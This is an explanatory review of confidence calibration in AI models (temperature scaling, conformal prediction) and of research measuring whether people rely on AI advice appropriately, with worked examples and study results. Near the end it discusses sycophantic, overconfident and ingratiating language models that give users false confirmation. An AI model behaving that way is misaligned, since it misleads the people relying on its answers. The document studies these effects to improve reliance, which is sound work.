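The evidence on whether longer reasoning improves calibration is mixed. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* that more reasoning raised accuracy on graduate-level science questions by 10.8% and reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5%. On short questions about obscure facts, accuracy hardly rose and ECE got worse. More reasoning also made the models more confident on questions they got wrong however long they reasoned.

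*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) found a larger effect when Gemini 2.5 Flash judged how confident climate scientists were in various statements. The model overestimated their confidence by 6 points without reasoning and by 21 points with a reasoning budget of 384 tokens. By contrast, *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that long reasoning reduced overconfidence on tasks with several solutions. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test, GPT-5 also had a better Brier score at standard effort (0.117) than at low effort (0.141), though high effort (0.121) brought no further gain.

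Most of these results fit one explanation. Reasoning helps when it can lead to the answer, as in a calculation or a search for more solutions. If the model never learned the fact it needs, more reasoning mostly adds arguments for a guess. A long chain of reasoning about an obscure fact is therefore not a reason to believe the confidence percentage at the end.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, which Chuan Guo and colleagues recommended for neural networks in 2017, corrects overconfident probabilities without retraining the model. Before a model calculates probabilities, it gives each option *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ. Temperature scaling divides all these scores by one number, *T*:

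*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

If two options score 3 and 0, the first has a probability of 95% at *T* = 1 and 82% at *T* = 2. Developers try different values of *T* on held-out questions with known answers and keep the one that makes the probabilities most accurate. Changing *T* doesn't change how the options rank, so the model gives the same answers.

A single temperature can't correct overconfidence in some answers and underconfidence in others. If the 100 questions in the earlier example had two options each, a temperature of about 1.6 would lower the 90% answers to the correct 80%, but it would also lower the 60% answers to 56%, when they should rise to 65%. ECE would still fall from 0.08 to about 0.03.

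In the four models Xiao and colleagues tested, temperature scaling cut ECE by between 42% and 60% on questions like those used to set the temperature. On different questions, the same temperatures cut ECE by 74% in one model and only 12% in another. Xiao and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on questions with known answers, which lowered ECE to between 0.02 and 0.07 on similar questions. Developers can rescale stated percentages in a way similar to temperature scaling, but Xi and colleagues found that the adjustment rarely carries over to new kinds of question.

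### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, gives the doctor a list of possible diagnoses instead of a percentage. The list contains the true one at least 90% of the time, or at whatever rate the developers choose. They build it in four steps:

1. Take 99 scans with known diagnoses that played no part in training.
2. Score the true diagnosis for each scan as 1 minus the probability that the program gave it. If the program gave it 70%, the score is 0.3.
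3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. Say it is 0.85.
4. For each new scan, list every diagnosis that scores no more than 0.85, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

If the program gives pneumonia 92%, a tumour 5% and scarring 3%, the list contains only pneumonia. If it gives them 45%, 35% and 20%, the list contains all three, and the doctor can see that the program has ruled nothing out.

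The guarantee follows from counting. If the new scan comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, the score of its true diagnosis is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 scores. The list includes the true diagnosis whenever that rank is 90 or lower, which happens 90% of the time. (Ties can only raise this figure.) The guarantee holds even if the program's probabilities are poorly calibrated or make no sense, but a poor program gets a higher cut-off and produces longer lists.

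The 90% is an average over all patients. If 80% of scans come from the hospital's new machine and 20% from the portable one, the lists could include the true diagnosis for 95% of the first group and only 70% of the second, since 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. Short lists can also be less reliable. If 60 of 100 lists name a single diagnosis and 51 of those are right, the overall rate is still 90% when 39 of the other 40 lists include the true diagnosis. A doctor who reads "90% guaranteed" above a single diagnosis would trust it too much, because single-diagnosis lists are right only 85% of the time.

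Developers can guarantee a 90% rate for each machine by setting a separate cut-off for each. This takes at least nine held-out scans per machine, and many more for a cut-off other than the worst score in the sample. They can't do the same for each patient, because nobody has a collection of past patients exactly like that patient. A cut-off's true rate also depends on which scans were held out. With 99 of them, it typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points.

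The argument fails under distribution shift, because the new score is no longer equally likely to have every rank. If the share of portable scans rises from 20% to 60%, the lists will include the true diagnosis only 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80% of the time, while the screen still shows 90%. Developers who know how the mix has changed can give portable scans more weight when they set the cut-off. They can also raise the cut-off whenever recent lists have left out the true diagnosis too often, but for tumours it may take months to find out which lists were wrong.

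## Measuring whether people's trust is calibrated

A program that displays 90% confidence but is right 80% of the time misleads a doctor only if she relies on that figure. To find out whether she does, researchers can ask her how much she trusts the program or count how often she agrees with it. Both methods are easy, but neither shows whether she trusts the program in the right cases.

### Ratings and agreement rates

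*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) used a typical questionnaire. After judging a series of hotel reviews with an AI's help, people rated four statements from 1 to 7, such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy." Another statement, about whether the AI kept the person's best interests in mind, fits poorly with a program that sorts reviews. Ratings collected only once, at the end, also can't show whether someone trusted the AI more when it was right than when it was wrong.

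Ratings also predict behaviour only loosely. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how far they followed its advice. Stated reliance therefore accounted for about 18% (0.425²) of the variation in behaviour.

Agreement rates measure behaviour, but they count a lot of agreement that has nothing to do with reliance. Suppose a doctor and a program separately judge whether each of 100 scans shows a tumour. Both are right on 56 scans, only the doctor is right on 14, only the program is right on 24, and both are wrong on 6. A doctor who never looks at the program's answers will still agree with it on 62 scans.

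### Two answers with advice in between

To tell whether someone relied on an AI's advice or agreed with it by coincidence, researchers need to know what that person would have answered alone. In the standard experiment, participants answer, see the AI's advice and then answer again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used a procedure like this with two or more steps.

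The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Suppose the doctor switches to the program's answer on 18 of the 24 scans where only the program is right, and keeps her own on 7 of the 14 where only she is right. When the program agrees with her, she doesn't change her answer. The table shows how two common schemes classify her decisions:

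| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional scheme | Schemmer and colleagues | Scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Under-reliance | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Over-reliance | 7 |
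| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | 7 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | 56 |

The traditional scheme uses only the advice and the final answer, so it counts the six scans that the doctor would have got wrong anyway as over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues leave out every case in which the AI confirms the person's first answer, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on herself. They also think it matters ethically whether an AI led someone to make a mistake or only failed to prevent one.

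They summarise the remaining cases with two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switches to the advice. For the doctor, this is 18/24 = 0.75.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person keeps her answer. For the doctor, this is 7/14 = 0.5.

A perfect judge of advice would score 1 on both measures. Schemmer and colleagues don't expect anyone to achieve this, partly because some AI errors follow no pattern that a person could notice.

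Raees and Papangelis found little agreement on which measures to use. Ten of the 22 studies followed the traditional scheme, ten followed Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a third scheme by Cabitza and colleagues. In that one, switching from a wrong answer to right advice is called "beneficial over-reliance". Most of the studies reported several measures, which give very different impressions of the same doctor:

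| Measure | Result for the doctor | Studies using it |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that are right | 81/100 = 81% | 16 |
| Final answers that match the advice | 87/100 = 87% | 8 |
| Switches to the advice, among disagreements | 25/38 = 66% | 8 |
| Right final answers, among disagreements | 25/38 = 66% | 5 |
| Relative AI reliance | 18/24 = 75% | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 7/14 = 50% | 9 |

Thirteen studies reported a rate of "over-reliance", but the rate depends on what the researchers divide by. The formula that Raees and Papangelis give divides the seven right answers that the doctor abandoned by all 38 disagreements, which gives 18%. Dividing them by only the 14 disagreements in which she was right gives 50%. Under the traditional scheme, the rate is 65%, because she ended up with a wrong answer on 13 of the 20 scans where the program was wrong. Comparing over-reliance across experiments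 therefore requires checking which formula each one used.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their two ratios on 199 people who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. About half of them also saw which words had influenced the AI's advice. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong.

| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
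|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Average trust rating (1 to 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |

The rise in relative AI reliance was borderline statistically significant, and the drop in self-reliance could easily be due to chance. Trust ratings hardly differed, so a questionnaire alone would not have detected the change in behaviour.

Schemmer and colleagues took the high self-reliance of the group without highlights as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. This seems too generous, because the group followed right advice 29.6% of the time and wrong advice 28.1% of the time. Someone who switched at random in 30% of disagreements would get almost the same result, scoring 30% on AI reliance and 70% on self-reliance. People who saw the highlights followed right advice 38.9% of the time and wrong advice 30.5% of the time, so they could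 tell the two apart slightly. A high score on either ratio means little by itself, because someone who always switches gets a perfect score on AI reliance and someone who never switches gets one on self-reliance.

### Relying the right amount and in the right cases

Studies often find that people working with an AI do worse than the AI would have done alone, yet make most of their avoidable mistakes by accepting its wrong advice. The first finding suggests that they should have followed the AI more, and the second that they should have followed it less. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance mixes up how often people follow the AI with how well they choose when to follow it.

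Their framework separates the two by comparing a person's score with what a perfectly rational decision-maker could achieve by choosing between the same two answers. For the doctor, who scored 81, it works like this:

- Her *reliance level* is the share of disagreements in which she ends up with the program's answer. She followed it 25 times out of 38, or 66%.
- The *baseline* is the better score of always following the program and never following it. The program alone gets 80 scans right and the doctor alone gets 70, so the baseline is 80.
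- The *benchmark* is the score from choosing the right answer whenever either of them has it, which is 56 + 24 + 14 = 94. This takes a reliance level of 24/38, or 63%. A higher level is over-reliance and a lower one is under-reliance.
- The *benchmark at her own reliance level* is the best possible score for someone who follows the program exactly 25 times. Such a person would follow it on all 24 scans where only it is right and on one where it is wrong, and would score 56 + 24 + 13 = 93.

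Guo and colleagues then divide the doctor's shortfall into two losses, measured against the 14 points between the baseline and the benchmark:

Reliance loss = (94 − 93)/14 = 1/14

Discrimination loss = (93 − 81)/14 = 12/14

Reliance loss comes from following the program too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss, which has nothing to do with unfair treatment, comes from following it in the wrong cases. The doctor relies on the program almost exactly as much as she should, so adjusting the amount would gain her at most one more correct scan. Choosing better when to rely on it could gain her twelve. She has some sense of when the program is right, since following it on 25 randomly chosen disagreements would give her an average score of only about 77.

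Other doctors with the same first answers could need quite different help:

| | Doctor A | Doctor B | Doctor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the program when only it was right | 18 of 24 | 15 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Kept her answer when only she was right | 7 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Final score | 81 | 85 | 78 |
| Reliance level | 66% | 39% | 84% |
| Reliance loss | 1/14 | 9/14 | 8/14 |
| Discrimination loss | 12/14 | 0 | 8/14 |

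Doctor A is the one in the example. Doctor B never follows wrong advice, so encouraging her to follow the program more could help a lot. Doctor C illustrates the puzzle. She scores lower than the program alone, yet 12 of her 16 avoidable mistakes come from accepting its wrong answers. She follows the program too often and also chooses badly when to follow it. If she always followed it, she would rely on it even more, but her score would at least rise to 80.

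Guo and colleagues measure losses in points because some departures from the ideal reliance level do no harm. For instance, if a person and an AI were both guessing, it wouldn't matter whether the person followed the AI. Points can also reflect how serious an error is, which the simple ratios can't. A hospital could count a missed tumour as ten times as bad as a false alarm.

### What people could have known

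The benchmark of 94 assumes that the doctor could know the right choice in each of the 38 disagreements. If nothing about the scan or the two answers shows who is more likely to be right in a given disagreement, the best policy is to follow the program every time, because it is right in 24 of the 38. That policy scores 80, so the benchmark equals the baseline. There is then no gap between them to divide into losses, and the doctor's extra point is due to luck.

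What the doctor could have known usually lies somewhere in between. Suppose that 20 of the disagreements concern scans from the hospital's new machine, where the program is right 18 times, and 18 concern scans from the portable one, where it is right 6 times. If the doctor can't know anything else, she should follow the program on the new machine and herself on the portable one. This gives a benchmark of 56 + 18 + 12 = 86. Someone who follows the program 25 times does best to follow it on all 20 scans from the new machine and on five portable ones, and would average about 84.3. The doctor's reliance loss is now 28% of the possible gain instead of 7%, and her discrimination loss is 56% instead of 86%. These percentages changed because we changed the assumption about what she could have known, while her behaviour stayed the same.

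Experiments often use texts that appear only once, so researchers can't observe how often the AI is right on identical cases. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate the benchmark in two ways. One assumes a rational person could have predicted the recorded outcomes, which makes the benchmark too high. The other groups similar cases and assumes the rational person knows only how often each side is right in each group, which makes the benchmark too low. Their main conclusions held under both methods.

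Researchers may also give participants too little information to make a good decision. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. Thirty-nine drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only ten of these had at least one version of the experiment that gave participants enough information for a rational person to work out the best response.

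In one of their examples, people in an imaginary study decide whether to book a flight. Booking a punctual flight earns 50 cents and booking a delayed one costs a dollar. Turning down a punctual flight costs 50 cents and turning down a delayed one earns 80 cents. If the chance of a delay is 40%, booking loses 10 cents on average and not booking earns 2 cents. The right decision is therefore not to book, even though the flight will probably be on time. A researcher who judged this decision only by whether the flight was on time would call it a mistake 60% of the time. People who don't know the payments or the chance of a delay can only guess what the researchers want, so their answers are weak evidence of whether they rely on the AI too much.

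### What explanations did in a large experiment

By 2020, several experiments had found that people make better decisions when an AI explains its advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that in every such experiment they reviewed, the AI alone would have done better than the people using it. In one, people predicted incomes with 65% accuracy on their own and 73% with the AI, while the AI alone reached 75%. In such a study, explanations would have improved people's accuracy even if they simply persuaded people to obey the AI.

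Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, so that people could not get the best results just by following the AI. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the exam questions. People who judged reviews could earn a bonus for getting more than 90% right, which they could not do by copying the AI. They were told after each answer whether it was right.

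Some participants worked alone, and others saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The rest also saw explanations for the AI's top answer, its top two answers, or one or two answers depending on its confidence. For reviews, LIME or one of the researchers chose words to highlight as the explanation. For the exam, a researcher wrote a short argument for each possible answer, drawing partly on a preparation book.

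People working with the AI were more accurate on average than either people or the AI alone, whichever version they saw. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time, and those who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89%. Also explaining the top answer gave 88%, and adding explanations of any kind did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. On beer reviews and exam questions, explaining the top answer made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether or not it was correct.

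On book reviews, however, the same kind of explanation raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were easy for people to spot, so participants may have learned to be careful. Participants' opinions of the AI were again a poor guide to their performance. On the exam, 63% of people who saw explanations that varied with the AI's confidence found its help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only the confidence, but the first group was no more accurate.

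People saw the AI's advice before they answered, so there are no first answers from which to calculate Schemmer and colleagues' ratios. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed the exam results, they treated each missing first answer as a draw from the range of answers people gave to that question. They confirmed that people had relied on the AI too much, but this over-reliance caused very little loss. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss.

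Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should help people tell when the AI is likely to be right. A warning to trust the AI less might help if over-reliance were the main problem. The exam explanations were badly suited to helping people judge the AI's answers, because the researcher wrote them in the same tone for right and wrong ones. They were plausible but not faithful, so a reader could catch an error only by finding a flaw in the argument.

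A newer experiment shows why the two kinds of loss need separate measures. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but there was no evidence that they helped people tell right advice from wrong. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. When most advice is right, a combined score can rise just because people follow more of it. If an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, someone who follows its advice in a random 70% of cases behaves appropriately 62 times. Someone who follows it in a random 90% does so 74 times, without better judgment.

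### When the AI is much better than the person

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, also asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI in the study was right 87% of the time, while people alone were right about 51% of the time, little better than guessing. Seeing the AI's answer improved people's accuracy by about 21%, and seeing it with a statement of the AI's accuracy improved it by about 46%, to roughly 75%. Lai and Tan measured trust by how often people accepted the AI's answer. By that measure, even telling people that the AI was inaccurate made them trust it more than telling them nothing about its accuracy.

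Guo and colleagues found that even a perfectly rational person in this experiment would have done only slightly better by adding her own judgment than by always following the AI, so the design was poorly suited to testing whether people and an AI can do better together. The reanalysis still found a difference that acceptance rates don't show. Highlighted words and a statement of the AI's accuracy led to similar reliance losses, but people who saw the statement had a smaller discrimination loss.

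Guo and colleagues also reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, while others saw the AI's answer along with the question. Answering first reduced reliance loss but slightly increased discrimination loss. The standard experiment asks for a first answer, so it changes the behaviour that researchers want to measure. A doctor who normally sees a program's marks as soon as she opens a scan may rely on them more at work than in a study that asks for her own answer first.

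Her expertise could matter too. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, and seven of the studies only simulated the AI. Most measured isolated decisions, so they show little about how reliance changes after months of use.

### Decisions without a known right answer

All these measures require knowing which answers were right. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* objects that this isn't possible for many real decisions. It gives the example of a hiker who reaches a fork in the fog as a storm approaches. An AI correctly tells her that the left path is shorter, and she takes it. The path has no trees to shelter her from the rain, and she slips on the wet ground and injures her head. By the usual measures, she relied on the AI appropriately. But she might have done better to turn back or wait for the fog to clear, and an experiment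 that only asks whether to accept the advice leaves those options out.

Benk and Sokol's paper uses decision theory's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, people know all the options and possible outcomes, even if they don't know the probabilities. In a large world, they don't know all the options and outcomes, and may not be sure what they want. Measures of calibrated trust are based on the assumptions that there is a right answer, that the standard for judging it stays the same, and that somebody has already settled what the decision is about. An AI can change that standard by changing its user's goals during the conversation. Benk and Sokol accept that trust calibration works for small worlds, but they think researchers often turn a large-world problem into a small-world one to make it measurable, and then draw conclusions about the original problem.

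They direct this criticism at Guo and colleagues in particular, whose framework they say works only because the decision problem is already settled. Hullman and colleagues had responded to this kind of objection two years earlier. To show that someone decided badly, a researcher needs a standard for what a good decision would have been, given what the person knew. Any experiment that scores people's decisions under uncertainty has such a standard, even if the researchers never state it. Leaving it vague makes it impossible to tell whether people reasoned badly or understood the task differently, and doesn't make the experiment more realistic. Hullman and colleagues limit their rules to studies that judge decisions, and Guo and colleagues accept that a choice between two answers doesn't suit every real case.

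Benk and Sokol reply that this leaves out the situations that matter most. They would judge a decision by its process, including whether the hiker framed the problem in a way that reflected her goals and chose a strategy that suited the problem. They admit that most people would find it absurd to call her choice successful after a head injury.

The two sides are mostly talking about different decisions, so they disagree less than it seems. A biopsy can show whether a spot is a tumour, so a hospital can measure whether its doctors rely on the scan program in the right cases. Whether a frail patient of 85 should have the tumour removed depends on what she wants from the years she has left, and she may change her mind as she discusses it. That decision can't be given a score such as 94. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral advice, which people increasingly seek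 from chatbots, may also have no single correct answer.

Such advice usually contains some claims that researchers can check. If a chatbot tells the patient how many people her age survive the operation, an experiment can measure whether she believes the figure when it is right and doubts it when it is wrong. The experiment can't measure in the same way whether she was right to let the chatbot persuade her that survival was what mattered.

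## What helps people rely on AI appropriately

Encouraging a doctor who follows a scan-reading program too rarely is much easier than helping one who follows it on the wrong scans to tell its correct marks from its incorrect ones. Raees and Papangelis reviewed experiments on how interventions affected appropriate reliance, and counted seven positive results, five negative ones and six with no clear effect. Making people think harder or offering them a second opinion tended to help. Showing the AI's uncertainty made no difference, and neither did explanations that used similar examples or important features. Some of the negative results came from circumstances that were not attempts to improve reliance, such as a difficult task or a bad first impression of the AI.

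An intervention helps people judge when to rely on an AI if it widens the gap between how often they follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. If both rates rise equally, people rely on the AI more but are no better at judging when to do so.

### Explanations and sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional chatbot that was wrong half the time. The chatbot's answers included an explanation written by ChatGPT, links to three web pages, both, or neither.

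| What came with the answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

Without explanations or sources, people followed Theta's wrong answers more than its right ones, because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers often sounded more likely. Explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more, without significantly changing the gap between them. Sources made people follow right answers more and wrong answers less.

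A simple accuracy score could hide this advantage. When half the chatbot's answers were wrong, people who saw only sources were right 52.6% of the time, compared with 47.7% for those who saw only explanations. If people behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right more than about 75% of the time, the explanation group would score higher, just because they follow more of the advice.

Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, the answer to a question about Brazil was yes, but the explanation put the country's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. Contradictions helped, but people still followed the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent.

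Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When people opened one, they were right on 37.0% of the questions that Theta got wrong, compared with 24.2% when they ignored the links, and they took about twice as long. More careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference in accuracy. The links in the study also led to real and mostly accurate pages, which users can't always count on.

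Asking a chatbot follow-up questions may help even less. In a smaller study by the same researchers, 16 people used ChatGPT to answer three questions each, then revisited them using suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking it why it might be wrong. Participants changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases but became more confident in 19.

### When checking is worth the effort

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) suggests that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and a doctor considers avoiding an error worth 20 minutes of her time. Checking an answer thoroughly is then worth 0.2 × 20 = 4 minutes to her on average. If she can only check by redoing the work, which takes ten minutes, she is better off accepting the answer. An explanation that lets her check it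 in two minutes makes checking worthwhile, but one that takes ten minutes to understand does not. If avoiding an error is worth an hour to her, checking is worth 12 minutes, and she should do it even without an explanation.

The experiments fit this account. When the task was hard, explanations reduced over-reliance compared with showing only the AI's predictions. Over-reliance rose when the explanations were harder to understand and fell when participants could earn a bonus for doing the task properly. Participants gave up money to work with an AI whose explanations were easier to understand. Vasconcelos et al. conclude that over-reliance is at least partly a strategic choice.

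This may explain why explanations so often fail. Checking an argument for an answer to a law school entrance exam question takes about as much thought as answering the question. A paragraph about Brazil's population is quick to read, but unless it contradicts itself, the reader has to look elsewhere to check whether it is true. An outline around a suspected tumour is more useful because a doctor can look at the spot and judge it, but it doesn't help her find a tumour that the program has missed.

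### Warnings and displays of uncertainty

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways to make people more careful. The 400 participants answered two hard questions from the LSAT law school exam and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. They then read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw plain advice. The second saw advice that ended with a reminder to verify it. The third saw advice with pink or red highlighting on words the model had given a low probability. The fourth saw reasoning that pointed to an answer without stating it.

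On the LSAT questions, the highlighting and the unstated answers made people better at resisting wrong advice. People also seemed to follow less of the right advice, though that drop could be due to chance. Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio between how often people followed helpful advice and how often they followed harmful advice, and it did so only on the LSAT questions, not on the jars. That result is fragile because it barely reached statistical significance and the researchers didn't correct for the many comparisons they made. They also expect people to stop noticing a warning that appears under every answer.

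None of the three interventions significantly improved people's final answers. On the LSAT questions, participants were right 36.0% of the time before the advice and 46.1% after it. They could have reached 62.1% by choosing correctly between their own answer and the AI's. In some conditions, their confidence rose more after a wrong choice than after a right one.

More detailed displays of uncertainty don't seem to help either. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from a language model, half of them wrong. Highlighting uncertain words in red raised agreement with right answers from 82.7% to 88.6% and with wrong answers from 51.7% to 57.3%. The gap stayed at about 31 points, so people relied on the model more but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Perhaps marking some words as uncertain made the rest look certain.

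Another group saw a diagram with a separate uncertainty figure for each step in the model's reasoning. They searched the web less than people who saw no uncertainty figures, and opened links for about 32% of the questions, compared with 56%. They may have relied on the diagram instead of checking, which is risky because language models are often overconfident. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in every group, and the differences could be due to chance.

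Developers can also warn people about an AI's weaknesses before they use it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, 418 people in the UK rated an AI's predictions for 15 images of skin lesions. Some first saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. Others also learned that slightly blurring or rotating an image could greatly change the prediction. The examples made no reliable difference. The warning had a small effect on ratings of individual predictions, mainly compared with people who had seen no examples, and it didn't reliably affect trust in the system as a whole.

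The set of 15 images that people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well their trust in individual predictions matched the AI's performance, while information given beforehand explained about 3%. The paper interprets this as a sign that people noticed how well the AI was doing, but the result could also arise if people gave similar ratings whichever set they saw. Someone who rates every prediction at 70 out of 100 will look well calibrated on a set where the AI is right 70% of the time and badly calibrated on one where it is right half the time. Consistent with this, the image set explained only about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves.

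### Making people think first

People can accept advice before they have thought about the question. A cognitive forcing function is a feature designed to prevent this, for instance by asking for an answer before showing the advice or by making people wait. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) found that such features reduced over-reliance significantly more than simple explanations did. But there was a trade-off between people's performance with a system and how much they trusted and liked it. The features also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking the most, although this group may have the least need for them.

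A hospital can require its doctors to answer before seeing the AI's answer, even if they dislike it, but a chatbot maker that required this of its users would risk losing them to a more convenient competitor. Reducing over-reliance also doesn't necessarily lead to better choices. In the arrest-prediction experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, answering first made people slightly worse at choosing when to follow the AI.

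### Adapting help to the user's trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested giving people extra help only when their trust was unusually high or low. Lay people answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed imaginary patients from their symptoms. Each participant worked through 30 cases with a simulated AI. They gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, made a final decision and learned which answer was correct. Then they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

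These trust ratings predicted what people did on the next case. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher.

When trust was below 5, the AI gave reasons for its next answer. At these times, the explanations cut under-reliance by 13% to 31% and raised the accuracy of final decisions by 10% to 19%. When trust was above 8, the AI gave reasons why it might be wrong, which cut over-reliance by 10% to 23% and raised accuracy by 8% to 20%. Showing either kind of explanation every time worked less well, and always showing supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate.

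These results are among the few that show people making better choices as well as changing how much they rely on AI. Srinivasan and Thomason added the share of wrong advice that people followed to the share of right advice that they rejected. That total falls only if the gap between how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice grows, and it fell by up to 38%. But the groups were small, with 30 lay people or 20 doctors in each. People who saw supporting explanations also had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, so the wait may explain part of the improvement.

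A pause can help even without an explanation. On the science questions, making people with high trust wait ten seconds after they saw the AI's answer reduced over-reliance. The researchers also showed people with low trust a message falsely claiming that the AI was thinking for ten seconds before it answered, but this had little effect.

Outside an experiment, users would have to report how much they trust the program after every case, or the program would have to infer it from their behaviour. The researchers tried several ways to infer it, and none was accurate enough. The simulated AI was right 64% to 71% of the time, so encouraging doubters to reconsider was usually good advice. With a much less accurate AI, presenting stronger arguments whenever users doubted it could do harm by persuading them to give up justified doubts.

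### Politeness and agreement

A chatbot's manner can change how much people rely on it, even when that manner is unrelated to the quality of the answer. In nine experiments with 450 people, *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) found that friendly openings such as "I'm happy to help!" made a language model seem more competent and increased reliance on it by 30%. The same phrase can precede a right or wrong answer, so it can't help people tell which they are getting. People also relied on models 10% more for questions that involved calculations, although language models can get these wrong too.

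Agreement is probably more dangerous than politeness, because people can mistake it for evidence that they are right. In the quiz tournament that Gor and colleagues studied, the human teams answered before they saw their AI teammates' suggestions. When a team was wrong and one of the AIs gave the same wrong answer, the team failed to switch to the correct answer 64.5% of the time. These AIs answered independently, whereas a chatbot that tends to agree with its user would give such false confirmation much more often. Srinivasan and Thomason identify sycophantic and overconfident language as ways that language models cause inappropriate reliance.

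### Admitting possible bias

A more promising approach is for a system to explain why a particular answer might be biased. In a doctoral thesis at TU Delft, *Designing for Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra (2024) tested this with 160 people who estimated the calories in photographs of 15 dishes. After making a guess, they saw an AI's guess with an explanation, said whether they thought the AI was better at the task, and chose between the two guesses.

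The basic explanation gave the source of the AI's data and its calorie count. Three longer versions emphasised honesty about uncertainty, openness about how the AI reached its answer, or openness about possible bias. For one curry, the last version disclosed that the people who labelled its ingredients were all from Western countries and none was a chef.

Mehrotra counted trust as appropriate when a participant chose the better guess, or either of two equally good ones, and also believed that whoever had made it was better at the task. The last column below leaves out the belief and counts only the choice:

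| Type of explanation | Appropriate trust | Chose a guess at least as good as the other |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 41.8% | 74.5% |
| Honest about uncertainty | 43.3% | 71.8% |
| Open about the process | 41.0% | 71.2% |
| Open about possible bias | 55.2% | 77.0% |

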